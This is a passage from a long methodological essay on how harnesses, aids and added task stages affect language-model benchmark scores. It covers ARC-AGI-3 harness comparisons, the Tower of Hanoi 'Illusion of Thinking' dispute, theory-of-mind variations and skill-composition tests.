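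The number also depends on how the teacher divides the problem. Elsewhere in the paper, the same egg problem has five steps, and the nine eggs appear only after the third, so the same model could have a k of 3. The broad categories of weakness are more stable. When An and colleagues repeated the ToT analysis with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common bottlenecks stayed the same.

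Testing each step by itself as well helps to find the weak one. An and colleagues did this, and the results weaken one of their arguments. On ToT, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time when it had help with finding the overlap between people's schedules, and 44% when it also had help with counting the possible meeting slots. The researchers see this as a sign that the skills interact. But the same model answered only 29% of slot-counting questions correctly in isolation. A model that weak at a step will usually fail any problem where it still has to do that step, so poor slot counting can explain the 22% without any interaction.

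Some of the isolated scores are hard to believe. Granite-3.3-8B solved 91% of the GSM8K problems but only 19% of the isolated questions that tested extracting numbers from a text, a skill nearly every word problem requires. Perhaps those questions made little sense without the surrounding problem. If so, the 29% may also be too low.

Failure on every version of a problem is ambiguous too. The teacher never reveals the last step, which in many ToT problems is to put the answer into a data format called JSON. Llama-3.2-3B did that correctly in only 38% of isolated tests, so it may have failed some of the problems "beyond help" because of formatting.

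### Extra attempts and missing numbers

A problem counts as rescued if the model solves at least one of its versions. The average ToT problem has 4.6 steps, which gives the model three or four extra attempts. Some of these attempts could succeed by luck or because the new wording is clearer.

To control for the wording, An and colleagues took ToT problems that three of the models had failed alone and solved with help, and replaced the revealed values with an empty placeholder. Accuracy fell from 100% to 7.6%, 14.4% and 13.3%. The starting figure was 100% because the control used only problems the models had solved with help, each at the level where the model had solved it. The researchers conclude that the gains come from the revealed values and not from the rewording.

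That is probably right for most of the gain, but the control has a flaw. In the example given to the teacher as a guide to rewriting, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The rewritten version gives his total spending ($130,000) and the rise in value ($120,000), but leaves out the $50,000 repair cost. If placeholders replace the two revealed numbers, even a perfect solver can't work out his profit, so the drop to 12% partly measures missing information. The researchers needed to know the highest possible score on their control, but they didn't measure it.

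A 12% success rate also matters when a model gets several attempts. Three independent attempts at 12% each would produce at least one success 32% of the time. Luck and rewording probably turn less than 32% of failures into successes, because attempts at the same problem are not fully independent and the 12% comes from problems the model had already solved with help. A better control would give the model as many rewordings of the original problem as there are aided versions. Each rewording would keep all the numbers and include no solved steps.

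*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that revise their own harness as they play a set of puzzle games. It compares them with an agent that keeps playing with an unchanged harness and still finds a clear benefit from the revisions.

The selection of problems matters as well. An and colleagues kept a problem only if the teacher could solve every aided version, which removed 42% of Math-Hard. They believe that the discarded problems were mostly ambiguous, though they acknowledge that the remaining Math-Hard problems may be easier. Their counts for Granite-3.3-8B suggest a bias on all three benchmarks:

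| Benchmark | Solved, among kept problems | Solved, among discarded problems |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91% | 69% |
| ToT Arithmetic | 32% | 22% |
| Math-Hard | 46% | 23% |

The rescue rates therefore describe problems that a larger model can break down reliably, and these are easier than average.

This casts doubt only on what an aided success shows about the part the teacher did, not on what it shows about the part the model still had to do. Given nine eggs at $2 each, the model multiplied correctly, so multiplication alone was not enough to make it fail.

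### Aids for seeing and remembering

The aids in STaD contain pieces of the answer. A game harness can instead help by changing the model's input and memory during play. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models on six well-known video games with two such aids, which researchers can switch on and off.

The perception module describes the screen in words. For grid games such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, it reads the positions from the game's program and lists them ("Box at (2,3)"), so the model doesn't have to work them out from a picture. The memory module keeps a record of recent moves and adds lessons about what to avoid.

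Excluding three models that can't read images, 60% of results beat random play without the harness and 86.7% beat it with the harness. These percentages match a count of the other ten models' average scores on the six games, where 36 of 60 beat random play without the harness and 52 of 60 did with it.

| Game | Models beating random play, harness off | Harness on | o4-mini's score, harness off | Harness on | Random play |
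|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy Crush | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 110.7 | 487.3 | 116.5 |
| 2048 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 97.6 | 120.6 | 100.4 |
| Sokoban | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Ace Attorney | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1,348 | 1,448 | 987 |
| Tetris | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 15.0 | 25.3 | 10.2 |

Almost all of the improvement by this measure comes from three games. The measure is also crude. With the harness, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 10.3 points at Tetris, which counts as beating the 10.2 of random play, even though it scored 11.7 without it.

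For two of the games, the benchmark also reports each module separately. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Model | Sokoban: no aid | Memory | Perception | Both | 2048: no aid | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
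| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

In Sokoban, adding the perception module greatly improved the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while adding only the memory module made no difference. Both models could evidently plan better than their unaided scores suggested. Whether the perception module removed an obstacle or replaced an ability depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Reading the screenshot is an obstacle if the researcher is studying planning, but if the question is whether a model can play a video game by looking at it, the module supplied a large part of the ability being tested.

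The last three models in the table scored zero at Sokoban in all four conditions, so they must have had some other problem as well. At 2048, their unaided scores were far below random play. Memory raised them by 37 to 54 points, but this only brought them to about the level of random play. A model that does worse than random must be making some systematic mistake, perhaps repeating a move that no longer changes the board. A list of recent moves might be enough to stop this, and avoiding such a mistake would be much less impressive than learning to plan.

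OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the study at most of the games, wrote the memory module's lessons for every model, so GPT-4o's aided score partly reflects o3's judgment. The module supplies the record and the lessons together, so these results don't show which of them helped.

The same problem arises when one model designs the harness for another. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revised the harness for models doing household tasks in a text-only simulation. Success rose from 77% to 98% for GPT-5.4, and from 53% to 97% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The gap between the two models nearly disappeared, but Opus may have put into the harness what the smaller model lacked, so the result doesn't show that the two were almost equally able all along.

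A harness that works well for one model can also work badly for another. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compared Claude Code, a commercial harness, with one written by Claude Opus 5.5. Switching to the Opus-written harness raised MiniMax M3's average score from 0.11 to 0.34, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse with it. Each model was tested on only five tasks, so one extra success could account for most of such a difference.

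### One model, two harnesses

The models in the games study date from 2024 and 2025. Later models are much stronger, but the harness still matters a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games on a colored grid. The games come with no instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many moves it needs compared with people.

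*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports results for the same model with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives the model its earlier observations and visible replies, in which it can leave itself notes. It discards the model's hidden reasoning after every move and drops the oldest turns once the history gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and summarizes a long history instead of cutting it. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

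| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 37-point gap is between best scores from different effort settings, and it grows to 45 points when both harnesses are compared at high effort. Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points under the Standard harness and less than one point under the Provider Adapter, where there was almost no room left to improve. An experimenter who used only one harness would get a very misleading idea of how much reasoning effort matters in these games.

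Comparisons between models are just as easy to get wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure is Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

Did the Provider Adapter remove an obstacle, or did it do part of the work? OpenAI had argued for the first answer in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized its history. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with both features, and it said that without them the model had to work out the game again on every move. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize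 then found an even larger gap in its own tests of Astra.

ARC Prize nevertheless prefers the Standard harness for comparing models. It argues that this harness supplies everything needed to solve the games while leaving the model to decide what to write down, and that a future general AI should be able to solve them that way. The two organizations agree that the harness matters but disagree about whether keeping good notes is part of the ability.

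An experiment in *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) suggests that keeping notes is a real demand. A small reasoning model, gpt-6-luna, saw a fact early in a task and needed it much later to choose between ten options. With the full history, it was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns, it was still right every time if it could look the fact up again. If it couldn't, it was right in 15 of 200 episodes, about what guessing would give.

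Lencevicius then added one sentence inviting the model to include in its replies any information to carry forward. Success rose to only 28.5%. The notes contained the fact in 21.5% of the episodes, and in those the model always answered correctly. The model could therefore use a note that contained the fact, but it seldom wrote one. A harness that keeps the full history removes the need to choose what to note. If good note-taking counts as part of the ability being tested, the harness is supplying part of that ability.

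OpenAI changed two settings at once, so its result can't show which mattered more. Lencevicius tried to separate their effects with Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games, moving from one official harness to the other in steps.

| Harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites notes | 9.2 |
| Summarizes old turns instead | 63.1 |
| The same, without the invitation to take notes | 36.3 |
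| Provider Adapter: also keeps the model's reasoning | 71.8 |

Summaries and the invitation to take notes together closed 86% of the gap, even though the harness kept no hidden reasoning. Without the invitation, summaries closed only 43%. But each score comes from one run per game, and Lencevicius chose games where the gap was already known to be large. Two runs of the same game under the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. In the third row, counting a different run of one game would raise the average from 36 to 50. Switching to summaries probably does help, since it raised the score in all four games, but the exact shares of the gap closed are unreliable.

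Some aids give the model much more outside help than either official harness does. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a harness that researchers designed by hand with three of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but in a further game the model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation keeps such systems off its official leaderboard because their scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed them. It does conclude from the 97.1% that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls well enough to win that game. This inference is sound, since the model still had to do both when using the harness.

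These effects also occur outside games. In *SpatialBench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38%, 48% and 62% on tasks in analyzing biological data with three different harnesses.

### When the aids don't help

The blogger derekjames reported the opposite experience in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (2026). In his ten-room text adventure, the player turns a crank in one room to rotate another room so that its two openings line up with the doorways around it. The agents often misinterpreted the crank as changing the exits of the room they were in, and they sometimes got through by luck.

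He added aids one after another, including a detailed memory, a map that updated as the agent moved, an inventory, and a routine that made the agent state hypotheses, predict results and revise its ideas. He also tried asking it to think about the world from an outside point of view. He tested models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that "Nothing really helped."

He stacked the aids, so the agent eventually had a memory, a map and a reasoning routine at the same time. The result is therefore more informative than separate trials would have been, since an agent with two problems can go on failing when an aid fixes only one. But a memory aid can't raise success by much if the agent hardly ever makes the one inference the puzzle depends on, so the aids might have been useful and still left the result unchanged.

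None of them supplied that inference. An obvious next step would be to tell the agent that the crank turns the other room, and that a green mark means an open passage between that room and its neighbor. If the agent then got through easily, its difficulty would probably have been connecting an action in one place with its effect in another, as derekjames suspects. If it still failed, something else would be causing the failure.

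The post gives no scores and no results for human players, so we can't rule out that the puzzle itself is confusing. The post may also be out of date. ARC-AGI-3 also requires agents to discover hidden rules, and Astra now does this nearly perfectly with a suitable harness.

### Telling the cases apart

Results from a simpler stage can help interpret an aided score. In the invented example, the warehouse agent's success rate rose from 41% to 79% when the harness kept the count for it. The agent still seems able to count, because it succeeded 90% of the time at stage two, where it only had to look up items and count them. If it lacked that ability, the problem should show up even in a minimal scenario, given enough runs.

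The company could next replace the automatic counter with an empty notepad, in which the agent has to write the count itself. Suppose success rose to 77%. That would suggest the agent could count while planning and lacked only a place to keep the number, so the automatic counter had removed an obstacle. If success rose only to 45%, the agent would mainly have needed something to count for it while it planned. The automatic counter would then have replaced an ability that the agent has in simple settings but loses in this one. The company could also test an automatic counter that displays an unrelated number, to check that the gain didn't come merely from a change in the prompt.

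The success rate the company should report depends on where it will use the agent. If every warehouse has an automatic counter, 79% is the relevant figure, and it doesn't matter much that the counter does some of the work. In any warehouse without one, the agent will succeed about 41% of the time.

The line between the model and its aids is harder to draw when the model makes the aid itself. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, try it on five games and revise it twice. Scores for the 27 resulting series of harnesses ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Unlike a harness designed by people, a good harness written by a model shows an ability of the model's own. But the ability to build a tool after practice on several games is different from the ability to play a new game without tools.

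## When a model fails at a new stage, is the added component to blame?

Adding a demand can change other parts of the task, just as adding an aid can. In the warehouse example, adding route planning also made the prompt and answer longer. A new stage may also require a different output format, use an unfamiliar phrase, or have no solution. Any of these can lower the score of a model that handles the added component well. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a staged series of puzzles that set off a public argument about this problem.

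### Puzzles that grow one piece at a time

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers didn't trust mathematics competitions as a measure because models may have seen the problems in training. On one American contest, people scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 while models scored lower, which would make sense if the 2024 problems had been in the training data. So the researchers chose four puzzles that they could enlarge a little at a time.

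| Puzzle | What they added | Moves needed at size n |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | A disk | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | A checker on each side | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | A pair of people | Roughly proportional to n (11 for three pairs) |
| Blocks World | Blocks to restack | Roughly proportional to n |

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

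The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on middle-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Claude with reasoning was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves) but failed at about eight (255 moves). In River Crossing it failed with only three pairs, making its first mistake as early as move four. The chains of thought grew longer with puzzle size but shortened near the point of failure, although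 the models had plenty of room to write more. Giving the models the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalize beyond a certain level of complexity.

One more disk is a small change to the puzzle but a large change to the answer, because

moves(n + 1) = 2 × moves(n) + 1

and the choice at each move stays about as easy as before. By the product rule, a model that got 99% of moves right at every size would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and practically none with ten disks. Its accuracy would seem to collapse, although it was as good at finding the next move as ever.

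But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the data. If Claude solved, say, 95% of the five-disk puzzles, it made about one error in 600 moves. In eight-disk puzzles the first error typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests a rate closer to one in 50. Claude also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with ten. So even the early moves seem to have been less reliable in larger puzzles. The length of the answer can't explain that, unless a model works differently from the start when the answer will be long.

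Critics also blamed chance, because models usually pick each token partly at random and a longer answer gives more opportunities for an unlucky pick. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off, and it failed at eight disks. With the randomness on, it had solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks.

### Impossible boats and unfinished answers

Lawsen (2025) replied on June 10, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the design of the tests had caused most of the collapse. One objection is beyond dispute. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle.

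Lawsen also argued that the models hit their token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. The revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution takes about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit.

The fallback argument is that the models chose to stop. One wrote that it would break off "to avoid making this too long". This would be a matter of propensity, since a model that doesn't write out 255 moves may still be able to. But stopping early leaves a correct list unfinished, and the checking program often found a wrong move near the beginning. The argument can't be dismissed entirely, because a tendency toward short answers might also make a model think less carefully, and the shrinking chains of thought are consistent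 with that.

Lawsen then changed the output format. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded with "very high accuracy" when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen gives no figures and acknowledges running too few trials. A bigger weakness is that the program is the same for 15 disks as for three. Asking for a program therefore removes both the long answer and the effect of adding disks, so it can't show which of the two made the models fail.

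It does show that the models had already learned the method, so supplying it, as Shojaee and colleagues did in one experiment, should have made little difference. They repeated the experiment with Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement. However, the method they supplied there was a general search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. The model still had to find the solution, so the experiment barely tested whether it could follow prescribed steps.

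According to Lawsen, the prompt for the Blocks World puzzle asked for the shortest solution, which is far harder than finding one of any length, though the checking program accepted both. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

### What the re-runs found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it ten attempts at each setting. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still failed at around eight disks. The researchers concluded that the difficulty lies in the puzzle's structure, not the length of the output.

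Their control addresses the token limit, but an attempt still needed 255 correct moves in a row, so even a low error rate could make most attempts fail. Continuing from the middle of a puzzle may also be less familiar to the model than solving it from the start. In Pushkin and Abbé's single-move tests, o4-mini rarely made mistakes on this puzzle.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini take turns. The pair did worse than a single copy and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress, so the harness itself seems to have added a difficulty here.

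The reversal in the River Crossing results is less complete than it looks. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across when the test included only solvable puzzles, but those puzzles used a boat for four. With that boat, two pairs can cross, one pair can return, and the pattern can repeat until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Each actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the rule about other people's agents never restricts a move. The hardest case was a much smaller puzzle, five pairs with a boat for three, which allows no such routine.

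So the larger boat removed most of the planning. The result is still relevant to the original dispute, because Gemini wrote out nearly 200 correct moves when each followed the same pattern. An answer of about that length is therefore not enough to make a model fail. Gemini also had little trouble with two-person boats, although the Apple team's models had failed with that size of boat and three pairs.

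The evidence still supports part of the original claim, that several leading models of early 2025 became unreliable at puzzles whose method they probably knew, long before they reached their token limits. It doesn't support the broader claim that reasoning itself fails at some level of complexity, because the point of failure varied too much with the puzzle, the model and how the researchers posed the problem. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that three features limit how well such models can learn a puzzle: the growth of the solution, the number of possible moves and how local the effect of each move is. Adding a piece changes these features differently in each puzzle.

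In Pushkin and Abbé's 2026 tests, even a newer model, GPT-5.2, failed certain Checkers Jumping moves. The length of the answer can't be the cause, since each answer was a single move. For a model like that, it is useful to ask what makes those positions hard.

### What does Sam think is in the bag?

Researchers made the puzzles larger, but in tests of reasoning about people's beliefs, models have failed after changes that should have made the problem easier.

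The classic false-belief task tests whether someone can distinguish another person's beliefs from the facts. In one version, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside, reads the label, and the test-taker must say what she thinks is in the bag. In earlier work by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. He compared its performance on such tasks to that of nine-year-old children.

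*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed details of the story so that Sam should no longer expect chocolate.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

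Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. A machine that answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly but fails at 213 × 261 has probably memorized answers rather than learned to multiply. This is a good reason to doubt the original success, but it doesn't show what went wrong in the altered stories. The model was also sensitive to meaningless changes. When the question was what Sam loves eating, a stray double space in the transparent-bag story switched GPT-3.5's preferred answer from popcorn to chocolate.

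*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar pattern in GPT-4, which performed as well as people on standard false-belief tasks but sometimes failed reworded versions. The standard tasks were probably in its training data.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the missing step by adding one inference at a time. In their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They ran 14 such stories 20 times each.

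| What the story states | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent, and she reads the label | 20% |
| The same, and anyone can see inside | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| ... and recognizes what it says | 27% |
| ... and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| ... and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Explaining that people can see into the container made no difference. Saying that Anna recognizes the contents raised the score by 70 points. The matched control, a sentence about recognizing what the label says, has the same length and structure and differs only in its last two words. It raised the score by just 7 points, so Pi and colleagues reject extra length as the main explanation.

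However, this control mentions the label again, and GPT-4 did worse with it than when Anna merely looked at the container. If the repeated mention makes the model more likely to answer "jam", comparing against this control exaggerates the benefit of recognizing the contents. The benefit is large in every comparison, but it falls from 63 points against this control to 50 against looking alone and 34 against visualizing.

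GPT-4 may have lacked an understanding of belief, or only some general knowledge about containers. The missing inference is that a person who looks at ice cream will realize it is ice cream. Pi and colleagues call this arguably a crucial part of understanding other minds, which seems right. They also note that people did relatively badly on the transparent version in another study, so some of the difficulty may come from the odd story, since people have little reason to read the label on a container they can see through.

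### From what a person knows to what they will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) kept the story fixed and changed the question. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The three questions are whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the can or report the mold, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers.

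| Model | What does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 98% | 58% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |

The newest model here is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the scores are best treated as historical. Gu and colleagues interpret them as a gap between identifying what others believe and applying that information. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score on the second question only from 50% to 63%. In one story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox but doesn't know it contains a venomous snake. GPT-4o reasoned that he would keep his distance because of the danger.

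The design rules out story length and content as causes of the drop, but the questions differ in more than the inference they require. A model that guessed whether Mary's purchase was reasonable would score about 50%, so a model that scores 10% is consistently giving the other answer, perhaps because it is answering a different question. "Reasonable" could mean reasonable given that the chips are moldy, or reasonable given what Mary knew. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the questions more consistently than models do, so the wording can't be completely unclear. Asking whether Mary acted reasonably given what she knew would show how much of the drop comes from the ambiguity.

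The main character is also unaware of the problem in every story, so the right answer to the first question is always "no" and the right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model inclined to give negative answers would do very well on the first question and very badly on the third, regardless of what it understood. This may explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored 92% on the first question while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62%. Stories in which Mary has seen the mold would reveal such a bias.

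A habit can't fully explain the failures of at least one strong model. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the person knew, its score rose from 67% to 97% on the second question and from 25% to 84% on the third. Claude could evidently use the information but often didn't unless reminded. The same reminder raised Llama-3.1-405B only from 10% to 26% on the third question, so the two models probably failed for different reasons. The reminder also hints that beliefs are relevant, so a control could remind the model of an unrelated question and answer instead.

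### Tests that change one property at a time

It is hard to change one thing in a handwritten story without changing others. *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a program to generate puzzles about relationships. A typical puzzle lists who is friends with whom and asks how many links separate two people. The researcher can separately set the number of people, the amount of irrelevant text, the order of the facts and the kind of names. The program can also generate fresh puzzles at any setting, which guards against leaked answers.

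Liu and colleagues lengthened the friendship puzzles by adding more people, irrelevant sentences about the people, or passages from old books. At equal prompt length, adding people hurt the 2024 models by far the most. Irrelevant text also did some harm, though for several models the harm from book passages leveled off. The extra people therefore caused most of the drop, but not all of it.

Even adding people can change two things at once, because a larger network can also have longer chains of friends. When the researchers sorted the results by chain length, most models did well at any length in networks of ten people, but in larger networks they were reliable only up to about six links. Within that range, Gemini Pro and GPT-4o got no worse as the network grew to 70 people, so their difficulty was with the combination of long chains and many names.

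Nearly all the models also did worse at comparing sizes when the facts came in random order than when each fact followed from the last. They did better when the facts matched reality (whales are larger than minnows) than when they contradicted it, and some scored below chance on the contradictory ones. Meaningless names such as "3x0Bn" gave results in between. A researcher who added new objects to a puzzle without controlling for how well the facts matched reality could easily mistake a clash with general knowledge for a limit on reasoning.

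A side effect can also make a harder question look easier. Liu and colleagues asked models for either the number of links between two people or the path connecting them. Anyone who can give the path can count the links, yet Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and a Mixtral model did better when asked for the path. The researchers suggest that the longer answer helped, presumably because it made the models write out their working. Donders's method also sometimes made a harder task look easier.

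Results from 2026 suggest that models now have little trouble with simple relations but still struggle with complex ones. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two facts about three people or things and asked about a relationship the facts implied. Large enough models answered reliably in most of the 14 settings, even with unfamiliar names. In *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), the accuracy of leading models fell sharply as problems in mathematics, biology and chemistry involved more complex relations. It also warns that longer prompts, different templates and extra background knowledge can lower scores for reasons that have little to do with relational reasoning.

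### Checks for telling a missing ability from a side effect

Each suspected side effect calls for a different check.

| Suspected cause | What to run | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | A reliable solver, under exactly the same rules | The solver fails too |
| The task is confusing | The same test with people | People fail too |
| The prompt is longer | The longer prompt with the old question | The score drops about as far as at the new stage |
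| The answer is longer | Part of the new problem, with an answer of the old length | The score recovers |
| The format is new | A finished solution for the model to copy out | Mistakes appear in the copy |
| The wording is unfamiliar | Several rewordings of both stages | The gap between stages depends on the wording |
| The model favors one answer | Cases where the opposite answer is right | Scores that were high become low |

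Reading the failed answers is another easy check. A correct list that stops early, an illegal move and a misplaced bracket all score zero, but they need different explanations.

The Tower of Hanoi is especially well suited to the check on answer length. In the standard solution to any puzzle with more than five disks, the first 31 moves carry the five smallest disks to another peg, which is the same task as solving the five-disk puzzle. A researcher could ask for only those 31 moves from puzzles with five, eight and twelve disks. The answers would be equally long and the moves equally hard. If accuracy fell as the number of disks rose, the larger puzzle itself would be causing the drop.

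If accuracy stayed the same, the researcher could score the first 31 moves of the attempts at full solutions. A model that makes those moves correctly when asked for 31, but gets them wrong when asked for 4,095, can find the moves. The prospect of the long answer would have made it fail.

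## Does passing a test of every part mean passing the whole?

A model that can do every part of a task can still fail the whole because the answer has to be long. But a model can also fail when it has to combine two skills in a task that needs only one short answer.

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues reported such failures in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. A model might know which country a park is in and what that country's capital is, yet name the wrong city when asked for the capital of the park's country. This is known as the compositionality gap. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Khandelwal and Pavlick define it as the share of examples in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong, and they found it again in newer models. The measure compares answers about the same park, so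 it doesn't need the product rule's assumption that the two steps fail independently.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) moved from two steps to any number of skills. It picks a topic and several skills at random and asks the model for a text that shows all of them. With 100 skills, 100 topics and four skills at a time, there are about 392 million possible prompts, so a model can't have memorized many of the answers. Grading the texts is hard, even for people. Yu and colleagues used language models as graders, noticed that the grades were biased by model family, and advised human spot checks. When a text is poor, it is also unclear whether the model lacked one of the skills or couldn't combine it with the others.

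### Two learned skills in one prompt

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) avoided both problems by teaching small models artificial skills whose answers a program can check. Each skill was a soft prompt. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it, and a soft prompt is a short block of such lists (20 here) that training adjusts directly. The lists needn't correspond to real words, and training doesn't change the model itself.

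Six of the skills transform a string of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and another swaps neighboring digits in pairs. With both blocks in front of the string 26647378, the model should shift and then swap:

26647378 → 66473782 → 66747328

The model has to answer with the last string immediately. The researchers trained it on about 100,000 examples of each skill. The skill could appear alongside operations the model could already perform, such as reversing the string, but no example combined two of the new skills. In a second set of tasks, the skills edited a short record, for instance by putting the surname first or doubling a total.

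The accuracy of skill A alone, P(A), is the share of correct answers when the prompt contains only A's block. The accuracy of A and B together is the share of correct answers when the prompt contains both blocks and the model has to apply A and then B. If each skill works as well in combination as it does alone, the product rule predicts a combined accuracy of P(A) × P(B). The researchers compared using both blocks in a single call with making two separate calls, in which the model first applies A and then receives its own answer in a new prompt with B.

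| Task and model | One call | Two calls | Pairs that interfered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100% | 27 of 27 |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% | 27 of 27 |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% | 27 of 27 |
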